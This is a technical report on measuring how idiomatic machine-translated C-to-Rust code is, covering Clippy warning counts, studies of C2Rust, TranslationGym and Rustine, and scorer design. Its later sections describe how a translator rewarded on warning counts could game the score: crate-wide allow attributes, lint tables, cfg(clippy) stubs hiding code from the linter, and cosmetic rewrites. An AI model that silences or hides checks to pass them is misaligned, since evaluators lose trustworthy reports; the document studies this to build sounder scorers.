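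*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* is the most detailed study of what Clippy finds in translated code. It covers seven coreutils programs (`cat`, `head`, `pwd`, `split`, `tail`, `truncate` and `uniq`), each in four versions:

- C2Rust's translation
- a translation by C2SaferRust, which has a language model rewrite C2Rust's output piece by piece
- a translation by TranslationGym, in which a language model translates each C function directly and repairs it using compiler errors and test results
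- a version written by experienced Rust developers for a public project that is reimplementing coreutils

The study's 18 categories allow a finer comparison than Clippy's own groups. Two of the researchers assigned each lint to a category, and the others reviewed the assignments. Eight categories concern internal quality, such as readability, redundancy and non-idiomatic code, and the other ten concern external quality, such as memory safety, performance and thread safety. A total warning count covers all 18, so much of what it measures is something other than idiomaticity.

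They ran Clippy on all the versions. Then they gave the same code to GPT-4o in chunks and asked it to find problems and assign each to one of the 18 categories.

Most of Clippy's warnings about C2Rust's and C2SaferRust's translations were for misleading, hard-to-read or redundant code. TranslationGym had far fewer warnings for misleading and hard-to-read code, but its rate of redundancy warnings was about ten times that of any other version. The human-written code had the lowest rates in most of the internal categories but still received documentation warnings, including one for a detailed comment whose first paragraph was too long.

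The researchers tested the differences with a Friedman test, which ranks the four versions of each program and asks whether the rankings are more consistent than chance would produce. They were, for both Clippy (p = 0.0012) and GPT-4o (p = 0.0004). A follow-up test then compared the versions in pairs:

| Pair | p-value, Clippy | p-value, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| C2Rust and human-written | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
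| C2SaferRust and human-written | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| C2Rust and TranslationGym | 0.103 | 0.036 |
| C2SaferRust and TranslationGym | 0.925 | 0.163 |
| TranslationGym and human-written | 0.347 | 0.729 |
| C2Rust and C2SaferRust | 0.347 | 0.925 |

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, Clippy distinguishes only C2Rust from human-written code, the two extremes. GPT-4o also distinguishes C2SaferRust from human-written code and C2Rust from TranslationGym.

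The study doesn't print the average ranks, but they can be calculated from the p-values and the number of programs. If 4 means the most warnings, the average ranks from Clippy are about 3.9 for C2Rust, 2.7 for C2SaferRust, 2.3 for TranslationGym and 1.1 for human-written code. The averages from GPT-4o are 3.7, 3.3, 1.9 and 1.1. Both methods give the same order, but the gap between C2SaferRust and TranslationGym is wide with GPT-4o and small with Clippy.

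Seven programs are too few for the high p-values to show that two versions are alike, though the study concludes from them that TranslationGym is close to human-written code and that C2SaferRust is close to C2Rust. In ENCRUST's counts, which come from the same seven programs and a fresh run of C2SaferRust, C2SaferRust has fewer warnings than C2Rust on every program and 39% fewer overall. A pairwise test on seven programs can easily miss a consistent difference like this.

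Program length also affects warning counts. C2Rust's seven translations total 65,117 lines and the human-written versions 10,465, so C2Rust would have about six times as many warnings even if both had the same rate per line. The study's charts show warnings per thousand lines of Rust, which makes C2Rust look better than raw counts would. The study does not say whether its statistical tests used rates or raw counts.

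Clippy reported nothing at all, for any version, in five of the categories:

- compatibility issues
- error handling
- runtime panic risks
- thread safety
- non-production code

GPT-4o found many problems in the first four of these, including error-handling and panic risks in the human-written code. The researchers give two reasons why Clippy didn't report them. Sometimes it warned about something else in the same code, such as missing safety documentation on a function that passes along a mutable global. At other times, as with C2Rust's `static mut` declarations, it gave no warning.

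Clippy's settings may also explain some of the apparent blind spots. The study classified all 803 lints but does not state which groups were switched on. The lints for `.unwrap()`, `panic!` and `todo!` belong to the restriction group, and if that group was off, Clippy could not have reported them as panic risks or non-production code. Other blind spots would remain with a different configuration, because much of what makes error handling good or bad depends on the design.

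GPT-4o's list isn't a reliable reference either. The study gives no false-positive rate for it, so a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. GPT-4o also sometimes ignored its instructions and made up categories, including "inconsistency" (eight times) and "magic_numbers" (six times). The researchers treat the two tools as complementary, which seems fair.

### The case for counting

Counting warnings needs no model calls and gives the same result every time if the Clippy version and settings stay the same. The count also separates human-written Rust from C2Rust's output with very little overlap, with average ranks of 1.1 and 3.9 respectively. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a translator does anything beyond mechanical conversion.

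The count can also agree with a close reading of the code. The researchers behind *Beyond Source Code* examined the translations of 285 programs by hand and noted which features of the C design had survived:

| Model received | Replaced the C algorithm with a cleaner one | Turned special values such as -1 into `Option` |
|---|---|---|
| specification only | 90.7% | 58.7% |
| code and specification | 67.6% | 45.5% |
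| code only | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The three settings ranked in the same order by warning count, and the differences between them were statistically significant. In this experiment, the settings with fewer warnings also kept less of the C structure. None of the studies discussed here asked people to rate individual translations for idiomaticity. Such ratings would show how closely the warning count matches a reader's judgement.

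However, nobody in that experiment was trying to lower the count. Seeing the C code led the model to keep the C design and to write the small habits that Clippy reports, so the two rose and fell together. A reward for fewer warnings can break that link, because the habits are much easier to change than the design. For many lints, the command `cargo clippy --fix` rewrites the code automatically without redesigning anything.

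An evaluator could set a fairer baseline by running the same command on C2Rust's output first, then giving a translator credit only for removing the warnings that remain. This would exclude the easiest gains, but not those from cosmetic rewrites that a language model can make by itself.

It would also help to publish more than the total. Okhravi and colleagues face a similar problem with unsafe code. Their tool counts the operations that require it but cannot identify which were necessary, so they report the raw numbers and describe the unsafe code. The equivalent for Clippy would be a count for each lint, the number of lines in both languages, and the exact version and command. A reader could then see whether a drop of 200 warnings came from 200 deleted `return` keywords or from a new design.

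## Warnings silenced by allow attributes and configuration

A single line that switches warnings off can also lower the count by 200. Silencing a warning without changing the code it concerns is called suppression, and Rust permits it because every linter is sometimes wrong. But the translator normally writes the files that control suppression, so it can lower its own warning count without improving any code.

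### Lint levels and scope

Every lint has a level, which determines what happens when code matches it. Rust's *Lint Levels*, a chapter of the compiler's manual, describes six of them:

| Level | Effect when code matches the lint | Can an attribute further inside the code lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | none | already the lowest |
| `expect` | none, but the compiler warns if nothing matches | yes |
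| `warn` | warning | yes |
| `force-warn` | warning | no |
| `deny` | error | yes |
| `forbid` | error | no, and trying to is itself an error |

Programmers can set `expect` only in the source code and `force-warn` only on the command line.

An `expect` attribute hides a warning just as `allow` does, but it produces its own warning if the code is later fixed and there is nothing left to hide. An `allow` stays in place unnoticed and will hide the next occurrence too. Rust's documentation for `allow` recommends `expect` for this reason. The protection is weaker for lint groups because, according to Rust's *Diagnostic attributes*, a single finding from the group satisfies the expectation. Placing `#![expect(clippy::all)]` at the top of a crate could therefore hide a hundred Clippy findings.

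How much code an attribute covers depends on its punctuation. `#[allow(...)]` covers the item that follows it, such as a function or a module. `#![allow(...)]`, with an exclamation mark, covers whatever contains it. At the top of `lib.rs` or `main.rs` that means the whole crate, but at the top of another file it means only that file's module. An attribute on an inner item overrides one further out:

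```rust
#![allow(clippy::needless_return)]      // the whole crate

#[warn(clippy::needless_return)]        // this module
mod parser {
    #[allow(clippy::needless_return)]   // this function
    pub fn next_token() -> i32 { return 0; }

    pub fn peek() -> i32 { return 0; }
}
```

Clippy reports the `return` in `peek` but not the one in `next_token`.

An attribute can name a group instead of a single lint, as `#![allow(clippy::all)]` does in version B of `max_of`. `#![allow(warnings)]` silences everything at the `warn` level from both the compiler and Clippy, and a text search for "clippy" won't find it.

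Allowing just a few lints can hide most Clippy warnings. *Unleashing the Power of Clippy in Real-World Rust Projects* (2023) surveyed the projects on crates.io, Rust's public package registry. The most common lint accounted for over half of all Clippy warnings and the top five for over 80%. Translated C probably has a different mix, but if its warnings are similarly concentrated, an attribute that allows the five most common lints would silence almost as many warnings as one that allows them all.

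### Other settings that change the count

A search for allow attributes misses several kinds of suppression. `Cargo.toml` can hold a table of lint levels, which cargo passes on to the compiler and Clippy as command-line flags. Two lines silence all the default lints without touching the source:

```toml
[lints.clippy]
all = "allow"
```

Rust's design document for the table explains that a package can also inherit its lint levels from a workspace, which is a group of packages that cargo manages together. The setting may then be in a parent directory, where a reviewer who opens only the package won't see it.

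Clippy's configuration file, `clippy.toml`, sets thresholds for its warnings. For example, Clippy by default reports functions with more than 7 parameters, according to Rust's *Lint Configuration Options*. A translator that raises this limit to 50 silences those warnings for nearly any program.

The oldest Rust version that a project declares it supports matters more. Clippy doesn't recommend features which that version lacks, and more than 70 lints depend on this setting. Two dozen of them have names beginning with `manual_`, and most of these report hand-written code for something Rust already provides, such as a loop that fills a slice with one value. Code translated from C has many such loops. Falsely declaring support for a very old version would therefore turn off some of the lints that best detect leftover C structure. It may also add a few warnings, because Clippy can report standard-library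 features that are too new for the declared version.

Under default settings, some design choices lower the warning count. Clippy skips 19 lints on exported items where its suggestion would break other crates, and the compiler doesn't report unused public functions in a library. A library translation that makes every item public may therefore have fewer warnings, although the TRACTOR rubric treats this as a sign of level 1 project structure. Comments can also lower the count, because Clippy normally suggests merging an `if` that contains only another `if`, but not when there is a comment between them.

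Conditional compilation can hide code from Clippy altogether. A program can test whether Clippy is running and show it something else:

```rust
#[cfg(not(clippy))]
pub fn max_of(v: &[i32], n: i32, out: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    // ... the body of version A
}

#[cfg(clippy)]
pub fn max_of(_v: &[i32], _n: i32, _out: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    0
}
```

Clippy checks the stub instead of the real function that the tests run. Rust's *Configuring Clippy* describes this technique for rare cases where an allow attribute is not enough, such as a huge generated function. Removing allow attributes would not expose the hidden code to Clippy.

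Many lints skip code that macros generate during compilation, because the programmer who used the macro may have no way to change it. Clippy's configuration pages give no general rule for this, so a scorer has to wrap a known violation in a macro and see whether the warning disappears. The second set of TRACTOR test programs includes C code with several layers of macros. If a translator reproduces them as Rust macros, its warning count could fall without anyone trying to lower it.

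Cargo also silences every lint in a project's dependencies to keep their warnings out of the build output. A scorer should therefore check that it runs Clippy on every package that contains translated code.

### Suppression in actual translations

Two published observations describe suppression distorting the scores of C-to-Rust translators. In one, Okhravi and colleagues saw project-wide allow attributes while evaluating translations for TRACTOR. Their script cannot distinguish such an attribute from a justified exception on a single line, so both improve the automated score. The manual review accounts for the difference, and they plan to improve the script. Their report contains no evaluation results, and so no figure for how common these attributes are. It also doesn't establish that any team added them to lower the lint count. A language model could have learned to add them from other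 people's code.

The header on C2Rust's "hello world" program switches off seven lints for the whole crate. Three cover naming conventions, and three cover unused code, unused assignments and variables unnecessarily marked as mutable. The last, `mutable_transmutes`, reports the conversion of a read-only reference into a writable one, which is undefined behaviour. All seven are compiler lints, so switching them off affects a count like *ENCRUST*'s, which includes the compiler's warnings, but not one that includes only Clippy's lints.

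C2Rust's default pipeline also suppresses Clippy warnings, according to a footnote in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*. Before comparing Rustine with the transpiler-based tools, the researchers changed those tools' configuration so that the warnings would appear. The footnote doesn't identify the setting, which can't have been the "hello world" header because that header names no Clippy lints.

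Nobody trained C2Rust to get a low lint count, and its developers may only have wanted to spare users thousands of warnings about code they knew was unidiomatic. Without the correction, the default settings would still have made its output look cleaner than it was. The correction also means that suppression is unlikely to explain why the study's transpiler output had almost no perf warnings.

How often translators suppress warnings is unknown. Nobody appears to have published a measurement for code written by language-model agents, in Rust or any other language. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of how programmers use suppression, says that evaluations of static analysis tools still overlook the practice.

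The closest example from an agent is in Java, where the system suppresses some warnings by design. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system in which one agent decides whether a warning is a real problem or a false alarm. Another agent then uses the first agent's explanation to fix the real problems and suppress the false alarms. Its instructions favour a comment that silences one line over an annotation that could silence a rule for a whole class, because the annotation might also hide warnings about code added later. However, the Java comment silences every rule on the line, whereas a Rust attribute can be limited to one lint and a small piece of code.

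This arrangement depends on the first agent's judgement. If the reward were based only on lowering the warning count, calling a difficult warning a false alarm would earn the same reward as fixing it and take less work.

### A justified exception

Some warnings deserve suppression. For `approx_constant`, the lint that recommends Rust's named constants, Okhravi and colleagues give this example of an acceptable exception:

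```rust
#[allow(clippy::approx_constant)]
pub const M_PI: f32 = 3.14159265358979323846_f32;
```

According to a comment above the attribute, the output must match the C program's byte for byte, and the C program calculates angles with 64-bit numbers, so Rust's 32-bit constant for π would be wrong.

The attribute is suitably narrow, since it silences one lint on one line, but the reason given for it doesn't apply to this code. Following the lint's advice would not have changed the output, because `M_PI` is a 32-bit number here and its digits round to the same 32-bit value as Rust's constant. The reason would also be wrong if `M_PI` were a 64-bit number, because Rust's 64-bit π is identical to C's.

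The exception would be justified if the C program had used fewer digits. Suppose it defines π as the 32-bit number 3.14159 and prints the area of a circle with a radius of 1,000, rounded to the nearest whole number. The C program prints 3141590, but a translation that uses Rust's constant would print 3141593 and fail a test that compares output. Here the translator should keep the digits and silence the lint on that line.

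Suppressing warnings is also reasonable for machine-generated declarations of C functions, which accounted for some of Rustine's correctness warnings. Nobody will edit these declarations by hand, so a scorer can exclude the file that contains them, as long as the scorer generates that file itself. Otherwise a translator could put its own code there.

### Controlling the configuration

The simplest fix is for the scorer to supply all the settings. Before counting, it deletes any `clippy.toml`, cargo's own configuration file (which can add compiler flags), and the lint tables in every `Cargo.toml`. It also sets the environment variable `CLIPPY_CONF_DIR` to a directory that the translator cannot write to. Clippy looks there for its configuration file before it checks the package's directory or the current one. The scorer's file should specify a Rust version, because Clippy otherwise takes the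 version from the translator's `Cargo.toml`.

The translator has to write the rest of the manifest, including the dependencies, so the scorer can't replace the whole file. The larger weakness is that attributes in the source code override ordinary settings from outside it. A translation that begins with `#![allow(clippy::all)]` silences Clippy whatever those settings are.

### Removing the attributes and counting again

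To find out what the attributes hide, a scorer can count twice:

1. Run Clippy on the translation as it stands, with the scorer's configuration, and save the findings. These are the visible warnings.
2. Make a copy and remove every `allow` and `expect` attribute from it.
3. Run Clippy on the copy with the flag `--cap-lints warn` and save the findings again.
4. Subtract the visible warnings from the new list. The rest are the hidden warnings.

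The flag in step 3 turns lint errors into warnings, because removing the attributes could otherwise stop the program from compiling. C2Rust's header, for instance, silences `mutable_transmutes`, which is an error by default. Because removing lines changes the line numbers, step 4 should match findings by lint and function. Both runs should count the same fixed list of lints. Otherwise a translation that turns on the strict pedantic group would get a worse score for it.

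Finding every attribute that silences a warning is hard because one may span several lines, sit inside a conditional attribute (`cfg_attr`), or come from a macro. A scorer can avoid the search by setting lints to `force-warn`, which no attribute can override and which requires no code edits. This level also prints warnings that an `expect` attribute would hide. The compiler's manual demonstrates the lint levels only with the compiler's own lints, so a scorer should first try `force-warn` on a file with a suppressed Clippy warning.

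Neither method reveals code behind `#[cfg(not(clippy))]`. The scorer can reject any translation that tests for Clippy, because a translated C program has no reason to compile different code under a linter.

A recount also doesn't separate justified suppressions from unjustified ones. The digits of π in the circle example would count against the translation just as a redundant `return` would.

### Forbidding suppression or requiring a reason

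With `forbid`, the compiler rejects any later attempt to allow a lint, so suppression fails immediately instead of being found in a recount. But it also rejects justified exceptions. A translator could respond by using Rust's constant in the circle program, which would change the output, and nobody would notice unless a test checked the area.

`forbid` also turns every remaining match into an error. One redundant `return` would fail the whole translation, which is too strict for a score meant to measure degrees of idiomaticity. `forbid` makes more sense for a few lints that should never match.

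Those lints need to be named individually. According to a comment in the Rust compiler's source code from around version 1.53, a bug once made the compiler ignore violations of `forbid` on a whole group. By that version, violations produced a warning, but still not an error. Anyone building a scorer that forbids a group should test that their compiler enforces the ban.

A milder rule permits suppression only with an explanation. Lint attributes accept a `reason`, for example `#[allow(clippy::approx_constant, reason = "digits match the C source")]`. Clippy's `allow_attributes_without_reason` lint reports attributes that lack one. That lint is off by default and depends on the declared Rust version, so the scorer must control both settings.

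The requirement makes suppression easier to review, but the check only confirms that a reason exists, not that it is true. A translator could attach "required for compatibility with C" to every attribute, and if a model judge reads the reasons, their wording may also influence its rating. Detailed reasons can be wrong too. The comment on `M_PI` is specific and technical, and a benchmark report used it as a model example, but it doesn't apply to the line below it.

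### Charging for hidden warnings

A scorer can also let the translator suppress warnings but penalize it for doing so. The size of the penalty matters, as an invented example shows. Two translators convert the same 2,000-line C program. The "quiet" translation switches off `needless_return` and `missing_safety_doc` for the whole crate and has four more allow attributes on single items. The "open" translation has only three allow attributes, each on a constant whose digits must match the C program. The quiet translation has the same three constants.

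| Warnings | Quiet | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 12 | 30 |
| Hidden by the crate-wide attribute | 74 | 0 |
| Hidden on a single item, not justified | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden on a single item, justified | 3 | 3 |
| Total after removing the attributes | 90 | 33 |

The quiet translation scores better in a plain Clippy run, with 12 warnings to the open translation's 30. A recount that leaves out only the justified exceptions gives 87 warnings for the quiet translation and still 30 for the open one. Per thousand lines of C, the quiet translation rises from 6 warnings to 43.5, while the open one stays at 15.

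A fixed penalty for each allow attribute doesn't necessarily correct the ranking. If a crate-wide attribute adds 10 penalty points and an attribute on a single item adds 1, the quiet translation scores 12 + 10 + 4 = 26 and the open one scores 30 + 3 = 33. The quiet translation still ranks better because its crate-wide attribute hides 74 warnings but adds only 10 points.

The penalty for an attribute should therefore be at least the number of unjustified warnings it hides, so that suppressing a warning scores no better than leaving it visible. An evaluator who cares about maintenance could add a further penalty for wide scope, since a crate-wide attribute will also silence warnings in code added later. This further penalty applies even to an attribute that currently hides nothing, which a recount alone would miss.

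In an evaluation, a person can check whether a few `allow` attributes on single items are justified, but nobody can check thousands of them during training. For training, it is safer to prepare the exemptions from the C source before translation starts. In the circle example, a script could list the numeric constants in the C program that are close to Rust's named constants but differ from them when rounded to the same type. The scorer would then excuse `approx_constant` only for those values, whatever reason the translator gives.

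## Renamed identifiers, iterator chains and wrappers over unchanged C structure

A translator can also clear a warning by changing the code it refers to, but the code's design may stay the same. Removing the allow attributes and counting again doesn't detect this, because no warning was suppressed.

Published translations contain many such rewrites. The examples below come from systems built to produce correct, safe or idiomatic Rust. None of the papers describes training a translator on an idiomaticity score, so the examples show what cosmetic rewrites look like but don't prove that a reward causes them. Some are also real but incomplete improvements.

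This section again uses version A of `max_of`, the line-by-line translation, as its example. The function takes a slice, a separate count and an output parameter, and returns 0 or -1.

### Names, loops and the `return` keyword

The Rust compiler warns about function and variable names that are not in lower case with underscores. If the C function were named `MaxOf`, keeping that name would trigger the `non_snake_case` warning, and renaming it `max_of` would clear the warning without changing the design. Version A's names already follow the convention. Longer names, such as `values` for `v`, matter only to readers. The rubric of Okhravi and colleagues lists abbreviations among the signs of level 2 naming, so expanding them can help a manual rating a little.

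Loops are more interesting because a real improvement can raise the warning count. Version A counts through the slice with a `while` loop. A tidier translator would write this:

```rust
for i in 1..n as usize {
    if v[i] > max {
        max = v[i];
    }
}
```

The `for` loop is better because it increments `i` automatically and needs one cast instead of two. But Clippy's style lint `needless_range_loop` warns about it because the loop variable is used only to index a slice. The older C-style loop gets no warning because the lint doesn't check `while` loops. It doesn't check closures either, so moving the `for` loop's body into a `for_each` closure, as version B does, removes the warning.

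| Version of `max_of` | Default Clippy warnings | Remaining C structure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (`needless_return`) | all of it |
| A without the word `return` at the end | 0 | all of it |
| the same, with a `for` loop | 1 (`needless_range_loop`) | all except the hand-kept counter |
| the same, with a `for_each` closure | 0 | all except the hand-kept counter |
| C | 0 | none |

These counts were worked out by hand from what each lint looks for, without running Clippy, so anyone relying on them should check them against their own Clippy version. If they are right, deleting one keyword gives version A the same perfect count as version C, and a translator rewarded for fewer warnings would also have a reason to avoid `for` loops. Okhravi and colleagues put both kinds of indexed loop at level 1, so a manual rating on their scale doesn't favor either one.

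Rustine produces a lot of manual indexing because it rewrites the C before translation to give each moving pointer an integer index, according to *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*. For example, `*w++`, which reads a value and advances the pointer, becomes `w[w_idx]` followed by `w_idx += 1`. This step makes the Rust safer, since the language model otherwise leaves far more raw pointers and unsafe code in it, but the program still steps through memory one position at a time.

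The function `GetMatch`, from the compression program zopfli, shows the outcome. In C it moves two pointers forward until their bytes differ or one pointer reaches an end marker. Rustine's version has no raw pointers, but it keeps a `while` loop with two index variables that always have the same value. The end marker has become a slice, and the loop uses only that slice's length. The return type is an `Option`, although the lines printed in the paper only ever return `Some`. If the caller cuts both slices to the right length first, Rust needs one line to find how many bytes match:

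```rust
scan.iter().zip(match_).take_while(|(a, b)| a == b).count()
```

`GetMatch` also kept its C capitals. A naming lint would report those and miss everything else.

### Rust types around C buffers and strings

A lint warning can point to leftover C structure, and clearing the warning can remove that clue without changing the structure. For example, Rustine made lengths unsigned but kept their bounds checks, which Clippy flagged. In a `max_of` function with an unsigned `n`, changing `n <= 0` to `n == 0` would clear the warning, but the function would still take the separate count that makes the check necessary.

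Manual buffer management can likewise remain after a buffer's type changes. The C project buffer doubles an array's capacity with `realloc`, which resizes a block of memory. Rustine translated this into Rust's own low-level `realloc` and mishandled alignment and pointer validity. Its automated debugging could not repair the code, so a developer replaced the raw memory with a `Vec`, Rust's growable array, which removed the unsafe code. But the repaired lines still double a separate `capacity` field and then resize the `Vec` to match, although a `Vec` tracks its own capacity and grows automatically.

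In another project, Rustine chose a `Vec` from the start but translated `realloc` as `resize`, which adds elements. Automated debugging changed this to `reserve`, which only makes room for them. The tests then passed, but the program still used its own logic for when to grow the array instead of leaving this to `Vec`.

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* gives a similar example from TranslationGym. The function `xrealloc_rust` accepts an `Option<Box<T>>` and returns a `Box<T>`, which are ordinary Rust types for memory with one owner. A comment says that a size of zero should return `None`, but the next statement crashes the program. The study recommends returning a `Result` so that callers can recover. That would improve error handling, but most Rust programs wouldn't need the function.

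C string handling is harder to spot once Rust's string methods replace the pointers. `set_program_name`, from the same study, records the name a program was started under. It also strips the `/.libs/` directory and `lt-` prefix that a build tool may have added. C2Rust's version does this with pointer offsets and C's `strncmp`, while C2SaferRust's version uses `rfind`, `ends_with` and `starts_with`. The study classes C2SaferRust's version as non-idiomatic because it still splits the path by hand instead of using Rust's `Path` type. That version also still stores raw pointers in the same global variables at the end.

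The fluent version is also wrong. The C code checks whether the seven characters before the file name are `/.libs/`. The Rust code takes everything after the last slash, then checks whether that piece ends with `/.libs/`. The piece contains no slash, so the check always fails and the code that strips the prefix never runs. A test would reveal this only if it started the program from a `.libs` directory.

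### Globals inside wrappers and locks

The C program `cat` keeps the name of its current input file in a global pointer, `infile`. C2Rust and C2SaferRust preserve it as a `static mut`. TranslationGym puts it behind a type called `InfileWrapper`, whose `get` method returns an `Option<String>`. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* counts this as safer, which is fair, since callers no longer handle a raw pointer.

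The global is still there, though. The wrapper copies the global's value on creation, but `get` reads the global instead of the copy. The function that uses the wrapper still returns -1 on failure. A real redesign would pass the file name to the functions that need it.

Clippy's only warning about the wrapper is that it has no `Default` implementation, the standard way to create a value without arguments. It doesn't report the `static mut` in the other two versions. So the best of the three designs gets a warning, which a few lines of boilerplate would clear. The study recommends adding them, but that seems doubtful for this type because the "default" value would depend on whatever the global held at the time.

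Locks are the other common wrapper. `max_of` has no global, but a translator could introduce one and use it in place of the output parameter:

```rust
static MAXIMUM: Mutex<i32> = Mutex::new(0);

pub fn max_of(v: &[i32], n: i32) -> i32 {
    // ... the check and the loop from version A
    *MAXIMUM.lock().unwrap() = max;
    0
}
```

This code has no `static mut`, unsafe code or output parameter. A scorer that counts any of those would report an improvement or no change, although the design is worse than version A's. Two threads that call the function at the same time can now overwrite each other's results.

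A lock can also break a program that worked in C, where any function may read a global at any time. In Rustine's translation of the game robotfindskitten, the function `process_input` locks the global that holds the robot's position. It still holds the lock when it calls other functions that need it, so the program hangs. The developer who repaired it released the lock before those calls. Passing the robot to each function as a parameter would have removed both the lock and the global.

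Sartakov had the same kind of trouble with iodine, a network tunnel. After the system put three of the client's global variables behind locks in one step, the tunnel connected but transferred no data. Wrapping them one at a time, with a test after each, exposed two locking mistakes that the compiler had not flagged.

### Safe signatures over unsafe bodies

If a function's signature doesn't include `unsafe`, callers shouldn't be able to cause a memory error by calling it. Removing `unsafe` makes the signature false if memory safety still depends on the caller. `dot_or_dotdot`, another function from the coreutils translations, tests whether a file name refers to the current directory or its parent. C2Rust's version takes a raw pointer and is marked `unsafe`. C2SaferRust's version takes the same raw pointer and converts it to a string inside an unsafe block, but has no `unsafe` in its signature.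 Safe code can therefore call it with an invalid pointer.

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* recommends keeping `unsafe` in such signatures unless the function fully contains the risk. Changing the parameter to a checked string type would be better still, since the conversion would then happen in the caller, which is where it's known what the pointer refers to. Clippy's correctness lint for this mistake, `not_unsafe_ptr_arg_deref`, covers only functions that other crates can call, so it doesn't check `dot_or_dotdot`, which is private.

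In another cosmetic change, the body reads a character by position, as the C did, but uses the iterator method `nth` instead of an index in square brackets, so a search for indexing would miss it.

The equivalent for `max_of` keeps version A's signature and passes the work to C2Rust's raw-pointer translation, here named `max_of_raw`:

```rust
pub fn max_of(v: &[i32], n: i32, out: &mut i32) -> i32 {
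    // SAFETY: v and out come from references, so both are valid.
    unsafe { max_of_raw(v.as_ptr(), n, out) }
}
```

The signature meets Sartakov's criteria on unsafe code and slices, and the comment supplies what the TRACTOR rubric requires at level 3. The comment is true, but it omits the key condition that `n` must not exceed the length of the slice. If it does, version A crashes, while this version reads memory past the end of the slice.

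In one TRACTOR translation, the unsafe wrapper never called the safe function, so anyone who read only the safe function would have rated code that the library's users never run.

According to Okhravi and colleagues, no tool can tell a wrapper that only converts types from one that also contains program logic, because that takes higher-level reasoning. The case they saw is easier to detect because nothing calls the safe function, which a call graph (a map of which functions call which) would show. The compiler's `dead_code` lint would also report the unused function, unless it is public or the file silences the lint, as C2Rust's standard header does.

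A translator could defeat both checks by calling the safe function and discarding the answer. An evaluator can test for this by making the safe function return something wrong. In the library version of `max_of`, that would mean changing `inner::max_of` to return `None` every time. If the library's tests still pass through the C interface, the wrapper isn't using the result. (The tests have to reach the wrapper with a non-empty array, or they would pass anyway.)

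### Counting what is left of the C design

Since warnings say so little about these rewrites, a scorer can count the surviving structure directly. Five features cover most of what happens in `max_of`:

- **Status codes:** functions that return an integer such as 0 or -1 to report success or failure.
- **Output parameters:** mutable references or pointers that a function writes to but never reads.
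- **Separate lengths:** an integer parameter that repeats what a slice already knows.
- **Indexed reads:** `v[i]`, and its equivalents with `offset` or `nth`.
- **Mutable globals:** `static mut`, and also any global inside a lock or an atomic.

Counted by hand, the versions of `max_of` compare as follows. The column for the safe wrapper includes the raw function underneath it.

| Feature | A | Closure | Lock | Safe wrapper | C |
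|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status codes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output parameters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate lengths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Indexed reads | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mutable globals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

The closure changes nothing, the lock moves one item to another row, and the wrapper increases the total. If only output parameters had been counted, the lock would have appeared to be an improvement.

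Text search is a poor way to count C constructs that remain after translation. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* found that some earlier tools had reported unreliable figures for raw pointers and unsafe code because they counted them with search patterns. It recalculated the figures from the compiler's representation of the program. Using the compiler's representation matters more for output parameters than for most features, because an `&mut i32` parameter may refer to a value that the function legitimately updates.

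Some of the counted constructs will be good Rust, such as an index into a lookup table, so zero is the wrong target for a real program. The count for human-written Rust that does the same job would be a more sensible baseline.

These counts can be gamed too. Version A could replace its plain status code with `Result<(), i32>`, returning `Err(-1)` on failure, and still write its answer through `out`. A translator could also reduce several output parameters to one by moving them into a struct. These changes take more work than deleting `return` because they alter the function's signature and therefore its callers, and the `Result` version does make errors harder to ignore.

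Sartakov's progress measure is a published example of counting leftovers. It starts from C2Rust's output and reports the percentage of certain C features that later work has removed:

100 × (1 − features remaining / features in C2Rust's output)

SAFE% is the percentage reduction in functions declared as `unsafe extern "C"` and annotations that export a C symbol. RUST% is the same measure for raw pointer arithmetic and low-level memory operations. For iodine, the first count fell from 251 to 11 and the second from 463 to 198, so SAFE% is about 95% and RUST% about 57%. Sartakov deliberately leaves out the number of unsafe blocks, because good refactoring often moves `unsafe` from a function's signature into a small block inside it.

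The fixed baseline is a strength, because a translator can't improve its percentage by padding the code. But neither percentage covers status codes, output parameters, separate lengths, indexing into slices or global state, so version A of `max_of` would score 100% on both.

At least some of the remaining 43% of pointer operations look like surviving C structure. They include indexing iodine's array of users and skipping bytes in network messages, which both work on the program's own data, and the program is now in Rust. Sartakov instead attributes the remaining operations to the boundary with C, where raw pointers are unavoidable.

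### Comparing the translation with the C source

An evaluator has to compare the Rust program with the C program to determine whether a feature came from the C and whether the translator had a good reason to keep it, because counts don't show either.

Function signatures are the easiest place to start. Version A has counterparts for all three parameters of the C `max_of` and for its integer return value. Version C keeps only the array parameter, and its return type covers both the answer and the case where there isn't one. A script can compare parameters this way across a whole program if it can match each C function to its Rust translation. Matching by name is simple when a translator adds a suffix, as TranslationGym does with `xrealloc_rust`. After a thorough renaming, the script would have to match functions by their position in the call graph.

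Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) compare a data structure in the same way in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. Their system, Reboot, translated mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C. The C structure that holds the regular-expression compiler's state matches the Rust one field by field, except that the Rust one lacks two groups of fields. The first group held the compiled program and a block of memory for temporary data so that the error-handling code could free them, which Rust does automatically. The second supported `setjmp` and `longjmp`, which C uses to jump out of several functions at once after an error. The Rust version returns a `Result` instead.

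Most of the fields survived, which is fine because a regular-expression compiler needs them in any language. The removed fields are better evidence of redesign, because each made up for something that C lacks and Rust has. The redesign also changed the signature and error handling of every function that uses the structure, whereas a cosmetic rewrite usually stays inside one function.

Call graphs can also help reveal unchanged C structure. An idiomatic translation would probably have no counterpart for C functions that only resize memory or free a structure. If every C function still has exactly one Rust equivalent, the translation is worth a closer look, though this doesn't prove poor style.

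It may also reflect how the translator works. Rustine first creates a Rust project with a module for each C source file, a placeholder for each function and one file for all the global variables. The language model then fills in the placeholders one unit at a time. Much of the C program's structure is therefore fixed before the model writes any Rust, so an evaluator who finds that structure in the output learns more about the pipeline than about the model's style.

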